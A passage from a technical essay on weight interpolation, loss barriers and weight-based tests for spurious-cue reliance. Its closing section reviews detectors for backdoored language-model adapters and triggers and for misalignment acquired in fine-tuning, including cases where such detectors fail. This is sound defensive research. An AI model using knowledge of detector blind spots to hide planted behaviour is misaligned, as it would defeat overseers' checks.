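All the intermediate models work. The one at 0.7 is more accurate than either parent and writes shorter answers than the Thinking version. Accuracy is above the weighted average of the parents' accuracies at 0.5 and 0.7, and slightly below it at 0.3. The model at 0.5 reasoned explicitly on 83% of the easiest problems but only about half of the hardest, so it did not use explicit reasoning mainly on the harder problems.

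Yang and colleagues conclude that the two versions are linearly connected because their weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, but that similarity doesn't establish linear connectivity. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of their length, and the loss could rise between them. The accuracy of the intermediate models is better evidence, though it doesn't measure the loss barrier.

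The results were less smooth for a second pair, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The midpoint's accuracy averaged 57.6% over all five problem sets, compared with 34.6% and 67.3% for the parents. But on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the midpoint scored 20.0%, about 12 points below the mean of its parents. The AIME sets are small, so this dip may be partly noise. Still, it shows that whether two models seem connected can depend on the problems tested.

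Researchers disagree about how gradual the change is. Yang and colleagues describe reasoning depth as a smooth spectrum. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports a "phase change" in reasoning ability between direct and thinking models. *OckBench* (2025) describes three stages, with stable reasoning starting at a weight of about 0.6 for the same Qwen models. The figures above fit both descriptions, because accuracy rises gradually while explicit reasoning appears abruptly.

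Even the abrupt change in behavior could come from a gradual change inside the model. If the log-odds of starting an explicit chain of reasoning increased linearly with the Thinking version's weight, a slope of 26 would give probabilities of about 1%, 64% and 99.7% at weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, close to the measured shares. A sudden change in behavior therefore does not by itself show that the two versions use different mechanisms.

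### A difference of degree or of kind

A defender of the sufficiency claim could reply that these models share most of their mechanism. On this view, pretraining creates the features, and fine-tuning only changes how much weight each one gets. The Instruct and Thinking versions might both be able to reason step by step, with the Thinking version much more likely to start. Compatibly with this view, *The Thinking Spectrum* suggests that averaging such models approximates the checkpoints that training a direct model into a thinking one would produce.

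In Yunis's experiments, connected networks share strong components, which supports this reply. Last-layer retraining also supports it, since it changes a network's strategy without changing its features. The planted shortcuts are harder to explain this way, because there was no reason for the models to learn each other's shortcuts, and the unshared shortcuts depended on different weights.

The reply also risks making the claim empty. In the two-cue example, the networks have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they too differ only in how much weight they give each feature. If a weight of zero counts as a difference of degree, then a classifier that uses only the animal shares a mechanism with one that uses only the background. The sufficiency claim would still hold, but a low barrier would no longer indicate whether two models get their answers for the same reasons.

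Researchers could separate the two possibilities by checking whether a cue that network A uses is present inside network B. They could freeze B's hidden layers and retrain only its last layer on data where the cue predicts the label. If B learns to use the cue, its hidden layers already carried the information. This test needs a control, because a simple cue such as a colored patch may be readable even from a network with random weights. A stricter test would find the directions in A's activations that carry the cue and remove the same directions from B's. If the networks differ only in how much they use the cue, this should reduce B's reliance on it. If B gets the cue from other directions or doesn't use it at all, the removal should have little effect on B's response to the cue.

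The strength of a cue's influence along the line between networks A and B could also help show whether B selects a cue that its classifier ignores. In the two-layer model of Lin and colleagues, if B selects the cue, the cue's influence on the scores at a fraction α of the way from A to B is 1 − α of what it was in A, or half at the midpoint. If B doesn't select the cue, the influence is (1 − α)² of what it was in A, or a quarter at the midpoint.

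This test gives stronger evidence for a difference of kind than for a difference of degree. In a fine-tuned network, layers that existed before fine-tuning may respond to a newly learned feature, so its influence could also change linearly. Cross-Task Linearity supports this, since features interpolate almost linearly even between networks fine-tuned for different tasks. The other network therefore may or may not have a counterpart to a cue that keeps half its influence at the midpoint, but it probably has none if the cue keeps only a quarter.

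## Inferring reliance on a spurious cue from the weights

A low barrier doesn't guarantee that two models share a mechanism, but barriers could still help identify models that rely on a spurious cue. The usual test requires shifted data, in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Such data may not exist, perhaps because every image in a hospital's archive came from the same scanner, or because nobody has thought of the cue. The BERT experiment suggests a substitute, since Juneja and colleagues divided their models into clusters without shifted examples.

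### Clustering runs without diagnostic data

The procedure is to fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model with different random seeds and cluster them by convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two copies' weights. Each copy's cluster is then a guess about its strategy.

The training data are enough to make this inference. Juneja and colleagues computed the gaps on the MNLI training set and needed HANS only to check the resulting clusters, which were still strongly related to accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs of HANS.

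The relationship is too weak to judge a single model by. With only 256 validation examples per line, the correlation with lexical overlap accuracy weakened to −0.65, which accounts for 42% of the variance. That could still be enough to choose which models to examine first.

Someone without diagnostic data would also have trouble choosing what to measure. Juneja and colleagues could tell that the convexity gap worked better than ordinary barrier height only because they could compare both with HANS scores.

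Comparing all 100 models with each other took 114 GPU-hours, or about 83 seconds per pair. Fine-tuning the 100 models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) took around 500 GPU-hours, and the whole study used about 994. Comparing one new model with 100 already trained ones would take a little over two hours.

A smaller set of runs takes less compute but may contain no models from the minority cluster. Twenty models would take about 100 GPU-hours to train and 4 to compare. If 12% of runs end up in the smaller cluster, as on MNLI, a set of 20 would include none of its models about 8% of the time, and a set of 10 about 28% of the time. Euclidean distance between the weights takes almost no compute and clustered the MNLI models about as well, so the gaps may not be worth computing.

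### Predicting the cluster early

If a run's cluster is already clear partway through training, a developer could stop unwanted runs early. In the QQP runs, models near the center of a cluster stayed in it, while some near the border drifted to the larger cluster. Early predictions should therefore be more reliable for models near the center.

Kwok and colleagues provide indirect support. When they trained image classifiers from random weights, changing a single weight near the start put a barrier between two otherwise identical runs, but making the same change later did not. The basin a run ends up in therefore seems to depend mostly on early training. Pretrained networks were far more stable, so the timing may differ in fine-tuning.

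However, predicting a model's cluster is useful only if the cluster corresponds to a strategy, and that correspondence was weak on QQP. It was much stronger on MNLI, but Juneja and colleagues did not track the MNLI models during training. They leave early prediction of strategies to future work, and their evidence shows mainly that cluster membership is stable.

### Which cluster uses the cue

The convexity gap between two models is the same in either order. Clustering models by these gaps can therefore show that two groups differ, but not which group relies on the cue.

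Cluster size is not enough to tell whether a model relies on a spurious cue. Rejecting models in the smaller cluster would have worked on MNLI, but on CoLA, the grammar task, it would have discarded the model that did best on sentences from new sources.

Accuracy on familiar examples is a better guide. It would have identified the better cluster on MNLI and QQP, but it did not predict that the CoLA outlier would generalize better.

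A more basic obstacle is that a correlation is spurious only relative to a task, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out. The background of a bird photograph is a shortcut for recognizing the bird but the relevant feature for recognizing the habitat. The same weights could suit one task and not the other, so someone has to specify which features the model should use.

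A small diagnostic set would be enough to label the clusters. On 50 lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, an average model from the larger MNLI cluster would get about 15 right and one from the smaller cluster about 5. But anyone who has those 50 pairs can test each model on them directly, without computing any gaps.

Clustering would be more useful when nobody knows what the cue is. One could take a model from each cluster, look for a pattern in the ordinary examples on which they disagree, and then write a diagnostic set. On average, two of the BERT models disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI validation set, or about 680 sentence pairs.

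If the suspected cue is known, the training data may be usable to test whether a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava first check their text classifiers on training examples that contain a cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. They compare how often the classifier predicts the suggested label on these examples and on examples without the cue. For word overlap, MNLI has 261 such exceptions. The check takes much less computation than clustering, but it requires exceptions in the training data, and a model that has memorized them would pass while still using the cue on new examples.

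Some sets of models also have no clusters to label. The RoBERTa models had large gaps between them but did not form clear groups. By contrast, *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports zero barrier, on both training and test data, along all nine lines between CLIP models fine-tuned by SGD on three image datasets. The fine-tuning used one labeled image per class, with a different selection of images for each of three seeds. If any of these models relied on different cues, clustering them by barrier would not reveal it.

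### Comparing a model with a known cue user

One way to label the result is to compare the tested model with a reference model known to use the cue. One could fine-tune the reference model from the same checkpoint on data in which the cue always predicts the label. A small gap between the two models would suggest that the tested model also uses the cue. This requires only ordinary data and one comparison per model.

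No one appears to have evaluated this test systematically, but earlier experiments indicate where it would give the wrong result. In the table, "flagged" means the test would classify the model as relying on the cue.

| Tested model | Reference model | Gap or barrier | Test result | Actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT model from the larger MNLI cluster | BERT model from the smaller cluster | Usually large | Not flagged | Fails about 70% of lexical overlap pairs on average |
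| CIFAR-10 classifier after gentle fine-tuning on clean photographs | The same classifier before fine-tuning | Near zero | Flagged | Still relies on the planted box |
| Bird classifier with a retrained last layer | The same classifier before retraining | Zero | Flagged | Worst-group accuracy up from 74.9% to 92.9% |

Only the second row is a correct result. The first row is a false negative if we want to know whether a model relies on word overlap at all. Most models in the larger cluster score below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test would find the 12 strongest cases and miss most of the others.

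The test does better if the goal is to find only models that score no higher than about 16%, the highest score among the 12. If scores in the larger cluster roughly follow a bell curve, about 9 of its 88 models would also score that low, so the test would find 12 of about 21 such models.

Barriers unrelated to the cue, such as those from a large learning rate, would cause more false negatives. The tested model could then use the same cue as the reference model and still have a large gap to it.

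The third row is a false positive. Retraining only the last layer cannot create a barrier, however much it reduces a model's reliance on the background. The models with planted shortcuts in the previous section would also cause false positives, because performance on the original task stayed high between models that had learned different shortcuts.

A second reference model, trained to ignore the cue, would help with some of these cases. The result would be informative only if the tested model had a small gap to one reference and a large gap to the other. Large gaps to both would probably come from something other than the cue, and no gap to either would leave the two strategies indistinguishable. One would still have to measure the test's error rates on models with known strategies, and making those models requires control over the cue in the training data. Anyone with that control can usually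 make shifted test data as well. The reference test therefore makes most sense when someone can share a reference model but not the data behind it.

### Concepts close to a classifier's weights

Some methods compare a classifier's weights with directions whose meaning is known, without using interpolation. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, which outputs a list of named concepts. BEE uses a model such as CLIP that represents images and text as vectors in the same space.

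BEE adds one linear layer to the frozen model, with a weight vector for each class. The vector for "fire truck" starts out equal to CLIP's representation of the words "fire truck", and training on labeled images then moves it. To find candidate cues, BEE captions the training images, extracts key phrases and removes those related to any of the classes. It scores each remaining concept c for class k by

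s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min over classes j of w_j · M(c),

where w_k is the trained weight vector of class k and M(c) is the representation of the concept. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.4 with the fire truck class and −0.1 with the least similar class, its score is 0.5. A concept that is equally similar to every class scores 0. BEE keeps the top concepts for each class, with a cutoff where the ranked scores level off.

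For ImageNet, one of the top concepts for "fire truck" was firemen. Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and another 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, with no fire truck in either set. The classifier labeled every picture in the first set correctly but only 5.3% of those in the second, and it labeled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". Other ImageNet models made similar mistakes to varying degrees. With the firemen present, accuracy fell to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and 81.5% for a Swin transformer.

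BEE can also work when the training data contain no exceptions to the cue. Păduraru and colleagues removed all the mismatched images from a bird dataset, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Ordinary training gave 43.2% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. When they penalized the classifier for associating BEE's concepts with one class more than another, accuracy rose to 57.9%. The same penalty with randomly chosen concepts gave 46.6%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right concepts. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the cue was gender, accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

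The score uses only the final weights and doesn't subtract the similarity that existed before training, so it doesn't measure the drift toward spurious concepts that Păduraru and colleagues describe. A concept can rank highly without the classifier having learned anything new about it. "Firemen" and "fire truck", for example, were probably close in CLIP's space from the start. The generated images are therefore an essential check.

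BEE also analyzes a linear layer that it trains itself, so it can't work from a finished network's weights alone. It needs the labeled training data, the class names and a text encoder that shares the image model's space. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, after which each new image encoder took about two minutes. BEE needs far less compute than training 100 models does, and its result identifies the cue. But it can find only cues that appear in its list of phrases, and no obvious phrase describes a rule such as word overlap.

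### Scanner information in fetal ultrasound models

A medical imaging network may represent which scanner took an image without using that information for its diagnosis. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) compares the weights of two classifiers that read the same features to try to determine whether the network uses the information.

The first classifier performs the clinical task. The researchers freeze the other layers and train a second linear classifier on the network's features to predict the scanner. They project the weights of both classifiers onto the directions in which the features vary most, keeping at least 50 directions and at least 99% of the variance. They then compute the cosine between each pair of weight vectors. These cosines were close to zero for unrelated tasks, which provides a baseline.

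They first applied the method to a network that identifies whether a fetal ultrasound image shows the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. The second classifier identified the scanner correctly for 76.8% of images, so the features contained a good deal of information about it. But the cosines between the two classifiers' weights were low, which the researchers took as evidence that the network wasn't using that information.

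Two smaller training sets were used to test whether the method could detect a shortcut. In the balanced set, each of three scanners supplied 300 images of each body part. In the biased set, about 70% of the images of each body part came from one scanner. The cosines stayed near the baseline for the balanced set and rose for the biased one. They rose most when one network learned to predict both the body part and the scanner.

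This result is weaker than it looks because the bias in the data could give either classifier a shortcut. If most head images come from one scanner, a classifier can use the scanner to recognize heads, but it can also use heads to recognize the scanner. Either would align the weights. The researchers acknowledge that the cosine doesn't show which of these happened, but they conclude that the clinical classifier learned a shortcut. The comparison would be more informative if the scanner classifier were trained on images with the same mix of anatomy from each scanner, since anatomy would no longer help it identify the scanner.

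A low cosine between the weights of a clinical classifier and a scanner classifier doesn't rule out shortcut learning, even if the cosine is zero. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ = s + n and z₂ = n, where s is 1 for one scanner and −1 for the other, and n varies between images for reasons unrelated to the scanner. The best scanner classifier has weights (1, −1), because z₁ − z₂ = s. A clinical classifier with weights (1, 1) has a cosine of 0 with it, but the clinical classifier's output is s + 2n, which changes by 2 when the scanner changes.

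The researchers then examined SA-SonoNet, a model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its output correlated moderately with cervical length, a standard clinical measure of risk, and only weakly with the scanner. It correlated strongly with birth weight, but the researchers treat that value as meaningless because the classifier for birth weight performed poorly. The method therefore depends on having a good classifier for each suspected cue.

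This analysis requires images labeled for each suspected cue. With those labels, one could also test the clinical classifier more directly by comparing its average output across scanners for images of the same body part. In the two-feature example, this comparison would reveal the dependence that the cosine misses.

### Planted triggers and other fine-tuned behavior

More recent methods analyze the internals of larger models. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a simpler network with interpretable features to imitate the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer. The weights of this simpler network show how strongly one feature promotes another. A feature counts as spurious if it strongly promotes a class but rarely appears with it. In an ImageNet classifier, the method identified graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars and bird feeders as one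 for hummingbirds.

Weights alone were not enough to identify the features CLIP relied on most. The researchers disabled the ten features most strongly connected to each class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 48% when they chose the features by weight alone, and to 22% when they also considered how often features were active together. The method could also miss the most common kind of shortcut. If nearly all the photographs of cows show grass, the method would count grass as a legitimate feature of cows because the two often appear together.

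Backdoor detectors have higher reported accuracy, but they look for a cue that an attacker planted. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that modify a frozen language model. They summarized each adapter by 20 statistics, such as how much of the weight change lies in its strongest direction, and trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. For each of three model families, it correctly classified all 50 harmless and 50 backdoored test adapters.

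The method raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show that the method would recognize a new kind. Like the clusters of BERT models, the statistics could be interpreted only with labeled examples.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) avoid labeled examples by comparing a fine-tuned language model with the original model. They extract the strongest directions of the difference between the two models' weights, then look for inputs that activate these directions unusually strongly or weakly. Across nine backdoor setups, the method caught 93% to 100% of trigger uses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When they used the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect to nearly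 random.

This approach suits rare triggers better than ordinary spurious cues. Word overlap is common in everyday sentence pairs, so the activations it causes would fall within the normal range, and the monitor would not flag them.

*Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, a post, describes the method most similar to the reference-model test. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other to get a direction for the trait. High cosine similarity between this direction and another model's weight change suggests that the other model has acquired the trait. The post reports preliminary evidence that this method can detect broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

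Whether a weight-based detector works depends on the direction it uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared weight changes with the direction that most steeply increases a measure of misalignment at the original weights. The weight changes of three broadly misaligned models had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with this direction, lower than that of a single training step on harmless chat. A detector based on this direction would have ranked the harmless step as more suspicious than the three misaligned models.
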